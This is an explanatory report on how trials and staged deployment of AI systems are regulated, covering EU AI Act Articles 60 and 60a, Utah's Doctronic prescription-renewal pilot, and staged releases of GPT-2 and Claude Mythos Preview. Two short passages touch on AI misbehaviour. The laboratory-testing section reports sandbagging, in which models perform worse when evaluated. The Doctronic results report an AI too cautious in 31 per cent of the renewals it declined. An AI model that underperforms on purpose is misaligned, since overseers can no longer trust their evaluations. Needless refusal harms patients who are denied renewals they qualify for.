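# Trial and staged deployment rules for advanced AI systems

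## What trial rules are made of

Trial and staged deployment rules determine when a new AI system may act in a live setting, on whom, for how long and under whose supervision, and what its developer must show before wider use. A trial uses a system in a live setting for a limited time and purpose to find out how it performs. Staged deployment releases a system in steps, each with more users, places, powers or autonomy than the one before. A bank runs a trial when it lets a chatbot answer 500 volunteers for a month. It stages the deployment if it then opens the chatbot to one region, and a year later to the whole country with permission to move money.

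The European Union and the US state of Utah have put trial and staged deployment rules into law, and AI developers write their own for releasing new models. Regulators face much the same problem with self-steering ships, cars and drones. Some of their rules set a number that the machine or its operator must meet. Others state a goal and call for caution but prescribe no test, and it is unclear whether such rules can hold back a company that wants to launch.

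### Why laboratory tests fall short

Developers test AI models before release, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between such tests and real use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Good scores do not reliably predict how a system will behave after release, which depends on how different people use it. No test before release can cover every way a system might fail. In some experiments, models have performed worse when evaluated than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging.

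Benchmarks both overestimate and underestimate what systems can do, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), partly because test questions leak into training data and partly because automated grading misses the practical point of a task. A good average score can also hide consistent failure for minority groups, for novice users or in unfamiliar settings, which *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls "distributional concealment".

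More realistic laboratory tests would help, and *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method for building them from real use cases. It also acknowledges that developers in sectors with sensitive data find it very hard to get enough real material to test on. The most realistic test cases for a hospital or a bank are found in its live service.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) counts a technology as experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and holds that much of the uncertainty about it falls only after it is introduced. This is partly because people do not always use a technology as its engineers intended, as *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* observes in applying his framework to AI at work. Van de Poel starts from David Collingridge's dilemma: early on,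 society can still change a technology but does not know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too entrenched to change. His solution, which is the basic argument for staged deployment, is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens, and use the findings to improve both the technology and its introduction.

### Why trials need rules

A live trial puts risk on people who never agreed to it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes how a self-driving car hit and killed a woman crossing an Arizona street on a dark night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human monitor behind the wheel, who was there to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

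Medicine handles this problem with informed consent, and some engineering ethicists have wanted to do the same for technology. Van de Poel doubts this can work. Nobody can list everyone a new technology might affect, and if everyone affected had to agree, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. The information a reasonable person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. One proposal is to let a representative group consent for the others. But if the group must be unanimous, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether that is still consent.

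There is also an economic argument for trial rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that AI systems impose costs on parties other than their developers, and some of those costs could exceed what a developer can pay in compensation. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore run more trials, and riskier ones, than the people around them would accept. Nobody can get each pedestrian's agreement, so a public rule serves as a rough substitute.

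### The seven parts

A full trial rule has seven parts. Many real rules lack one or more of them, and readers can usually learn more from these gaps than from the general statements of purpose.

- Entry condition: what the developer must have or show before the first live use, such as a test result, a licence, insurance or a written plan. A demanding condition calls for evidence about the system. A weak one calls only for paperwork about the company.
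- Limit on exposure: a cap on the amount of real-world use in a stage, which regulators can count in miles, users, cases or days. The cap bounds the harm that a hidden fault can do before anyone notices it. It often comes with limits on place, hours or type of customer.
- Supervision: who watches the system, and with what power to take over. The Arizona crash suggests that a rule should also deal with whether the supervisor is paying attention, since a person in the seat satisfied the form of supervision and prevented nothing.
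- Evidence to be gathered: what the developer must record during the stage, for example collisions, complaints or the number of times a human stepped in. Unless the rule settles this beforehand, the developer can choose the most flattering measure afterwards.
- Gate to the next stage: the decision point between two stages, with its conditions and the person or body that decides. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) supplies the reason for having one. A claim about performance covers only the users, environments and conditions in which someone measured it, so a move to a new city or a new group of customers needs fresh evidence.
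- Reporting: what the developer must disclose, to whom and how fast. A report to the regulator alone serves supervision, while publication also lets outsiders check the regulator.
- Power to stop: who can suspend or end the trial, on what grounds and how quickly. In *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, this belongs to the very idea of an experiment: somebody can cancel or adjust it, and people can withdraw if the results prove socially unacceptable.

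The parts of a trial rule depend on one another. A regulator with full power to stop a trial but no right to timely reports will tend to use that power after harm has occurred. A gate between stages is of little use unless someone specifies at the start what evidence is needed to pass it.

### Goals, prescriptions and management duties

Each of the seven parts can be written as a goal or a prescription. A goal-based rule states the outcome and leaves the regulated party to decide how to achieve it and how to prove it has done so. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, the test or the numerical value. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, give the example of a cliff, where a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over the edge and a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. For AI, *From Principles to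 Rules* contrasts a requirement that systems be "safe and secure" with a requirement to test them for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A goal can also be quite specific, such as the requirement that no single failure shall cause loss of life, an example from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

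The labels used for rules in statutes are muddled and unreliable. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study of high-hazard industries, instead sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. An order to fit a particular valve requires an action against one cause, while a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions requires a result for one cause. A duty to run a safety programme requires an action to address the whole problem, while a duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards requires a result for the whole problem.

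This scheme separates rules on outcomes from rules on management procedures, a distinction that the word "goal-based" tends to blur. An outcome rule concerns what happens to people, while a management rule concerns what the company does internally, usually its safety management system, meaning its audited procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risks. The National Academies list the typical contents as a risk analysis, a choice among possible controls, a written plan, training, record-keeping and periodic audits. Such a rule leaves the technology open but dictates how managers must work, so it is prescriptive in the ordinary sense. The National Academies nonetheless find that people commonly group "goal-based" and "management-based" regulation together.

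The difference matters because a company can comply fully with a management rule and still operate a dangerous system. It also affects who decides whether a system can go ahead. In British air traffic control, as Penny and colleagues describe it, the regulator approved a large organisation's safety management system, and the organisation then wrote and approved its own safety arguments, subject to audit. Smaller organisations typically had to send theirs to the regulator for approval.

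Many regimes mix these types of rule. In testimony on openparliament.ca, an official told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the official's regulator kept some prescriptive rules but also made operators prove that their solution for each well was safe, because driving at the speed limit does not mean driving safely. The arguments for and against each type of rule depend largely on how fast the technology changes and how much the regulator knows.

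### Precaution is a separate question

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has proven harm, usually by making its proponent show that it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread statement, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Precautionary principle*, puts the burden of proof on the proponent rather than the public. In the EU, by contrast, consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities can shift the burden to the producer case by case, but the European Commission said in a 2000 communication that this could not become a general rule.

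Precaution determines who must prove what before an activity starts, whether the proof is a number or an argument. For example, two invented rules for delivery robots are both prescriptive. One requires a robot to cover 10,000 supervised miles without striking anyone before it may run alone. The other lets any robot lighter than 100 kilograms run alone from the first day. An inspector can check compliance with either in an afternoon, but only the mileage rule is precautionary, because the weight rule would let a 90-kilogram robot run alone without evidence that it avoids hitting people. Goal-based rules vary in the same way. "Satisfy the regulator that the robot is safe before its first journey" is precautionary, while "operate the robot safely" leaves the authorities to show that the robot is dangerous once it is on the pavement.

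Confusion arises because prior approval is the usual tool of precaution and people often class it with prescription. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), for example, notes that licensing can count as a form of prescriptive regulation. But a regulator can just as well grant a licence based on an argument, without a fixed test.

### One requirement in three forms

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to decide customers' refund claims and pay the ones it approves. The regulator wants to protect customers from wrongful refusals and the retailer from wrongful payments. The wording and figures that follow are invented.

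The requirement might be written as a numerical test: "The agent must differ from trained staff on no more than 20 of 2,000 claims, drawn at random from those the staff decided in the past six months. In live use, it may not pay more than £200 without a person's approval." An inspector can rerun the sample, count the differences and search the payment log for refunds over £200 that no one approved, and a second inspector would get the same answer. They would not learn whether next month's claims will resemble the old ones, or how the errors are distributed. If 100 of the 2,000 claims came from customers writing in a second language and all 20 errors were in those claims, the agent would pass with an error rate of 1 per cent overall and 20 per cent for that group.

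As a management duty, the rule might read: "The retailer must keep a written plan of the ways in which the agent can wrong a customer, assign a named person to each safeguard, review a sample of decisions every week, run a complaints channel, record every change to the agent and pay for a yearly outside audit." This follows the approach Coglianese and Crum recommend for AI firms, in which the company writes its own plan for identifying and monitoring risks, adopts protective procedures and documents changes, and outsiders may audit the result. The inspector can ask for the plan, check that the reviews took place every week, interview the named people and follow one complaint from the customer's message to the change log. The rule sets no acceptable error rate, so an agent that wrongly refuses one claim in ten could stay in use, with its paperwork in order, until the retailer's own reviews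 found the fault and somebody acted on it.

Written as a goal, the rule might read: "The agent must treat customers fairly and must not cause them unjustified loss." This covers the second-language customers, whom the numerical test missed, and it will still apply when the claims change. But before launch there are no complaints or losses to measure, so the inspector can only judge the retailer's reasons for believing that the agent will meet the goal. The standard way to set out such reasons is a safety case.

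### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Penny and colleagues describe the version that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority was drafting for air traffic software. Its top claim was that the risks of the software were tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Four supporting claims had to hold, and they carry over to the refund agent fairly well:

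- The evidence comes from the version in use. If the supplier updates the model in March, test results from January need a further argument before they count.
- The written requirements capture what safety needs, which for the agent means that they define a fair refund correctly.
- Each requirement is traceable to the design and the finished software, and other functions do no harm. An agent that can also offer discounts might use them to talk customers out of valid claims.
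- The software does what the requirements state.

For each claim, the company supplies direct evidence, such as test results, and backing evidence that the direct evidence can be trusted, such as the qualifications of the staff who decided the comparison cases. The required rigour rises with the risk across five levels. The higher levels call for a second, independent argument, partly because testing alone cannot convincingly show that failures are more than about 100,000 hours apart.

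Even when a rule sets only a goal, an inspector can therefore check whether evidence is missing, whether it belongs to another version of the system, and whether a conclusion follows from it. The remaining judgement is whether the system is safe *enough*, a standard for which British law has a phrase.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects employers to control workplace risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case, Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), concerned whether a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal's test, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside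 the sacrifice. The courts have added little since, as HSE acknowledges, and its guidance (HSE, 2025) requires gross disproportion in every case but does not define "gross".

The test concerns injury and death, but the refund agent can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose wrongful refusals cost customers £20,000 a year, and a human check of every refusal would prevent nearly all of them. The check costs £40,000 in staff time and saves the retailer £10,000 in disputes. HSE's guidance deducts such savings, so the net sacrifice is £30,000, or one and a half times the customers' loss. That disproportion is hard to call gross, so the retailer should add the check even though it costs more than it saves. At a net sacrifice of £2 million, the ratio would be 100 to one and the retailer could fairly decline to add the check. At five to one, the retailer and the inspector could disagree in good faith,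 and the rule contains no figure that would settle the disagreement.

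## Trials of AI systems by permission: the EU AI Act and Utah

The European Union and Utah both let a company test an AI system on real people before the system meets the rules that would normally apply to it. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, sets the same conditions for every company, while Utah negotiates them case by case. Utah's best-known agreement lets an AI renew patients' prescriptions. Both regimes limit how long a trial may last and require someone to monitor it, but neither Article 60 of the Act nor the prescription agreement as signed contains a figure for how well the AI must perform.

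### The conditions of Article 60

The EU AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and Annex I lists EU product laws for goods that may contain AI. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A provider, meaning a company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, must normally meet the high-risk duties before it puts the system on the market. Article 60 allows it to run a trial first, which does not count as placing the system on the market as long as the company meets every condition.

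A software company that wants to test a tool for ranking job applicants, using real applications at three employers, must first write a real-world testing plan. The plan sets out the trial's purpose and method, where it will run, on whom and for how long, and how the company will organise and monitor it. The European Commission has to specify the plan's detailed elements in implementing acts, which are binding secondary rules. The Act's definition lists only general headings, so a plan to measure how fast the tool ranks people, but not how fairly, would still include a method as the definition requires.

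The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, in the country where it will test. The authority has to approve both the trial and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval, in which case the company must wait for an authorisation. Tacit approval weakens an otherwise precautionary rule, because a company that submits its plan on 1 March could start testing on 31 March without any official having read the plan.

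The company must also register the trial in an EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure, non-public section, and critical infrastructure has its own registration rule. Under Article 71, even the ordinary entries are visible only to the Commission and the market surveillance authorities unless the provider agrees to publication. The public therefore cannot use the database to find out how many trials are running, or whether there have been any.

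The trial may last no longer than its objectives require, and never more than six months. The company can extend it by up to six months without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why it needs the time. If the ranking tool went live on 1 April, it could run until the end of September, or until the end of the following March with the full extension.

### Consent, reversal and incidents

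Each applicant has to agree before taking part. *Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires the company to explain the trial's nature, aims and expected duration, any inconvenience, the right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The applicant receives a dated copy of the consent. Anyone who withdraws can demand immediate deletion of their personal data and must not be disadvantaged. These rules protect applicants but may distort the evidence, because if people who distrust automated ranking stay out, the trial won't show how the tool performs on them.

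Law enforcement may test a system without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible. For example, a police force testing software that flags suspected fraudsters could not realistically ask the suspects first. When this exception applies, neither the testing nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned. Read literally, this would stop the police from arresting anyone because the software flagged them. The provider must also delete these people's data after the test.

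During the trial, qualified people with the authority to intervene must oversee the system, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard its outputs. An employer can restore a wrongly rejected applicant to the shortlist while the job is open, but this helps the applicant much less once someone else has signed a contract. To be effective, the condition would therefore have to make the employer hold back its decisions until a person had checked them, which Article 60 does not explicitly require.

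The provider must report any serious incident, such as a death or grave harm to someone's health, to the authority and must immediately reduce the danger. If it cannot, it must suspend the trial until it can, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system. The authority can demand information, inspect without warning and, under Article 76, suspend or end a trial itself. The provider must tell the authority the final outcomes, but Article 60 does not require either of them to publish these. The provider is liable under EU and national law for any damage the trial causes.

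### Numbers and goals in Article 60

The numbers in Article 60 are all time limits: 30 days for an answer, six months for the trial and six more for an extension. Several other conditions are prescriptive but not numerical. An inspector can check from documents whether the provider has a plan, a registration, consent forms and an office or legal representative in the EU.

The conditions most directly related to safety are written as goals. The provider must give vulnerable people "appropriate" protection and have "suitably qualified" people oversee the trial "effectively". A company and an inspector could disagree about whether the provider has met each of these conditions, much as they could about gross disproportion under British safety law.

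The article limits how long a trial can run, but not how many people it can include. A trial on 500,000 applicants has to meet the same conditions as a trial on 50. The article also does not require stages, so a provider can start at full size on the first day if its plan provides for that. An authority that wants a small first group, or a minimum accuracy before a second employer uses the tool, has to ask for it, and its best chance to do so is during the 30 days it has to review the plan.

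### Sandboxes are a different route

Articles 57 and 58 of the Act provide for regulatory sandboxes, while Article 60 covers trials outside them. A sandbox is a controlled environment that a national authority sets up and supervises. The provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system. The authority then gives guidance and writes an exit report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance. A sandbox can include live testing, on terms and with safeguards that the authority and the participant agree on. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but is still liable for damage it causes.

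The Article 60 route offers no guidance and no such protection from fines. Its advantage is speed, which recital 141 in the preamble to the EU AI Act gives as the reason for the route. The provider deals with the authority only at the start and end of the trial and when something goes wrong, so the authority learns less about the system while the trial is running.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

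In 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 60 had covered only the uses listed in Annex III, but now also covers products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include those on toys and lifts. The Omnibus also added a separate provision to the Act, *Article 60a*, for the laws in Section B, which are mainly about transport, including cars, trains and aircraft.

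Article 60a requires a member state that wants trials of Section B products to adopt a framework for them, alone or with other states, and to notify the Commission before putting it into effect. One country may therefore permit trials that its neighbour does not. Where a framework exists, the authorities responsible for products and infrastructure must cooperate to remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to public infrastructure.

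The framework must include most of the Article 60 conditions, among them the time limit, informed consent, oversight, incident reports and liability. The provider and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 60a leaves out EU registration and the condition that people can reverse the system's outputs. It probably omits the reversal condition because of the products it covers, since nobody can undo a car's late braking the way a recruiter can reinstate a rejected applicant.

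The consent rule is harder to apply on a road. The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a trial, whom it defines as the people who participate. A passenger in a test car clearly participates, but it is uncertain whether a pedestrian crossing in front of the car does. If pedestrians count as subjects, no company could lawfully test on a public street. If they don't, the rule does not protect people in the position of the woman killed in Arizona, and national frameworks will have to protect them by other means, such as speed limits, restricted routes or a safety driver.

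### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to make "regulatory mitigation agreements". A company identifies a state rule that blocks its AI product, and the agency in charge of the rule agrees to relax it for that company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the state should update the rule. The office also calls its programme a sandbox, but the programme sets aside existing law, whatever the product's field.

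Doctronic, a health technology startup, applied to use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* has signatures from October 2025, despite being titled a draft. In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct for 12 months, as long as Doctronic follows the terms. Patients keep their right to sue. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

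A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity through an outside verification firm and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the photograph against records of dispensed prescriptions in the Surescripts network. The patient then answers questions about the condition being treated, whether the medicine works, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The AI is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

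### When the doctors step back

The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed on and a yearly review of the whole system.

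The signed text sets the first gate at 250 patients in total, but outside accounts described it differently. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, for example, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The state has since changed the rule to something close to that. Each medication group now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within it, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still has to approve the move.

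The new rule is considerably stricter. Under the original rule, the system could have been allowed to renew blood thinners unsupervised after renewing blood pressure tablets for 250 patients, even though the two involve different kinds of decisions. The signed drug list sorts medicines into at least nine classes. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Even then, 250 good decisions in a group would not rule out a rare and serious error.

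Neither version specifies how good the AI's decisions must be. The signed agreement names measures for the first phase, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The rule specifies exposure in numbers but leaves officials to judge performance. Later Utah agreements are more specific. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses and treats mild acne, must each reach agreement rates that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published.

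| Pilot | Review before prescriptions go out | Bar for the next phase | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Every renewal, until 250 in a medication group | No pass mark in the signed agreement; the office must approve | Signed terms: next 1,000 patients afterwards, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Over 98% agreement with doctors | Next 1,000 afterwards, with over 99% agreement, then monthly random samples |
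| Nolla Health | Every prescription, by two doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases | Weekly review afterwards, then at least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a rule that blocks the AI from going further, such as when an acne patient is pregnant. This addition in the Nolla terms is useful because an agreement rate counts a trivial difference of opinion and a dangerous prescription as one disagreement each. The terms also require the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement requires it to report complaints and any harm it learns of, but sets no deadline for urgent cases and has no automatic return to full review.

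### The excluded medicines

Doctronic's list contains about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, describes the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Outside clinicians recommended removing several more drugs before launch, and the state did so.

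The last exclusion is less complete than it appears. The signed list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, which lower cholesterol, though the same memorandum says recent blood tests can inform renewals of both. The memorandum also proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory values on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If these drugs need such checks, it is hard to argue that the list had already excluded the medicines for which test results matter most.

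For blood thinners, the office also proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill and referring any "yes" to a doctor. It proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days, followed by a review twice a year. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Flecainide has since come off the list, as has butalbital, an ingredient in headache medicines.

The memorandum also addresses the AI's limited information about the patient. A Surescripts record shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not whether a patient's kidneys are failing or a hospital stopped a medicine last week. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic illness, which is the pilot's setting. But it pointed out that pharmacists in most states can already issue limited refills on the dispensing history alone, and that by one estimate 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary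 care provider whose records the AI could consult. It therefore recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, without making either a condition of renewal, and record why any patients decline.

### Results so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, recorded two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had attacked the system and found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because the plan left most of those measurements to later phases.

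Results for the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31 per cent of the requests it did not approve.

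Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would accept about 65 of these and question about 7. After a second doctor's review, about 2 of the approvals would have neither doctor's support. Doctors would have approved about 9 of the 28 requests that the AI did not.

The 97 per cent agreement rate is less reliable than the 91 per cent rate. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had queried, so the extra review could raise the AI's score but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor accepted, some of which might also have been mistakes. Both doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask something. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Neither rate would meet the 98 per cent threshold in Legion's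 agreement, assuming that both pilots count agreement in the same way.

In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah described the AI's caution as good, while Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be a reasonable improvement for patients who were turned away needlessly, but the agreement rates were measured before any such change. The signed agreement provides for continuous improvement of the AI and has no clause restarting the count of reviewed patients after an update. An inspector applying the logic of a safety case would want an argument that the old results still hold after an update.

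Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. Utah had therefore learned how often doctors agree with the AI, but not yet how renewals turn out without a doctor's prior review.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On medical grounds, the board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and decide whether the treatment still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may spend months or years on the wrong therapy.

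A day later, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving each renewal, and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The doctor's approval is a good answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but that answer stops applying once the pilot enters phase two. The power to modify or cancel the pilot would carry more weight if the signed benchmarks had values that the pilot could miss.

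Other bodies objected mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians opposed any system that lets AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, and said that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe for independent use. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned of human review becoming "episodic rather than continuous". Drug Topics (2026) carried the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

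These criticisms are strongest where harm develops without symptoms, because the AI relies largely on what patients report. They are weaker when the AI is compared with current practice. The state's May memorandum describes doctors who, when covering for colleagues, approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Patients who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking their medicine. A fair test would compare the AI's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way, which agreement rates do not do.

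Liability was also a problem. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office's current rules forbid participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

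The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that the state announced on 5 October, for pelvic floor therapy, prescription refills and acne. It also describes agreements with two large health systems for future trials.

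### From trial to ordinary use

To sell a high-risk system in the EU, a company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. It does not have to run a trial first, and completing one does not give it the right to sell. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. Article 15 again sets a goal, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company with the ranking tool could therefore sell it after a mediocre trial if it judged the results good enough. The authority would have the final outcomes on file and could challenge that judgement, but the Act does not require it to approve the results before the launch.

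On paper, Utah requires more. When an agreement ends, the old rule applies again, however well the AI performed, and only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule permanently. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant up to two 12-month extensions, each requiring a new decision.

Yet the signed agreement sets no upper limit on patients in phase three. Once the office clears a medication group for that phase, the AI could renew those medicines for anyone in Utah who qualifies, while doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of the renewals each month. For patients, this would differ little from ordinary use, and it could happen before the legislature had decided anything.

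## How AI developers stage their own releases, and the laws that bind them

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in the same style, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, and their number is a rough measure of its size. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

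OpenAI used the intervals to study misuse, and gave larger versions to university partners before releasing them to the public. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a Cornell University survey in which people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone.

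The credibility scores are the most useful of these findings because they show how little the last step added. The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence, since nobody identifies a successful fake. OpenAI had set no threshold in advance, so it is hard to say what result would have led it to withhold the full model. It also had limited control over the timing, because in August two graduate students at Brown University published a model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description.

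OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the GPT-2 release, because it published the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone could keep a copy. OpenAI and its main American rivals now sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights on servers they control. They can therefore release a model to some customers before others, instead of releasing smaller versions first, and can cut off a customer's access.

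### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to some customers before others. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. He wrote that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it did not know what effect the model would have, whereas Anthropic could point to a particular danger.

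The danger with Mythos was hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers have since patched both, so outsiders can check these two examples, but they can't check the thousands of others until Anthropic publishes the details.

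Project Glasswing gave the model to vetted organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. There were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software. The entry condition, one of the seven parts of a trial rule, depended on who the partner was and what software it looked after. The model did not have to pass a test. Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction either. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks, but according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the model's documentation, Anthropic withheld Mythos on a separate judgement about cyber risk. That probably made the decision faster, but nobody could have held Anthropic to it, and the next model with similar abilities will need a new decision.

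Anthropic limited exposure by restricting the number of organisations with access to the model. It did not publish a cap on how much each could use it, and it encouraged heavy use by offering up to $100 million in free usage. Supervision depended largely on the choice of partners, which leaves a gap if anyone else gains access. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

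### What the first stage produced

Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published a first update after 45. By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. They were now finding flaws faster than people could check, disclose and patch them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), software maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, or about 6 per cent.

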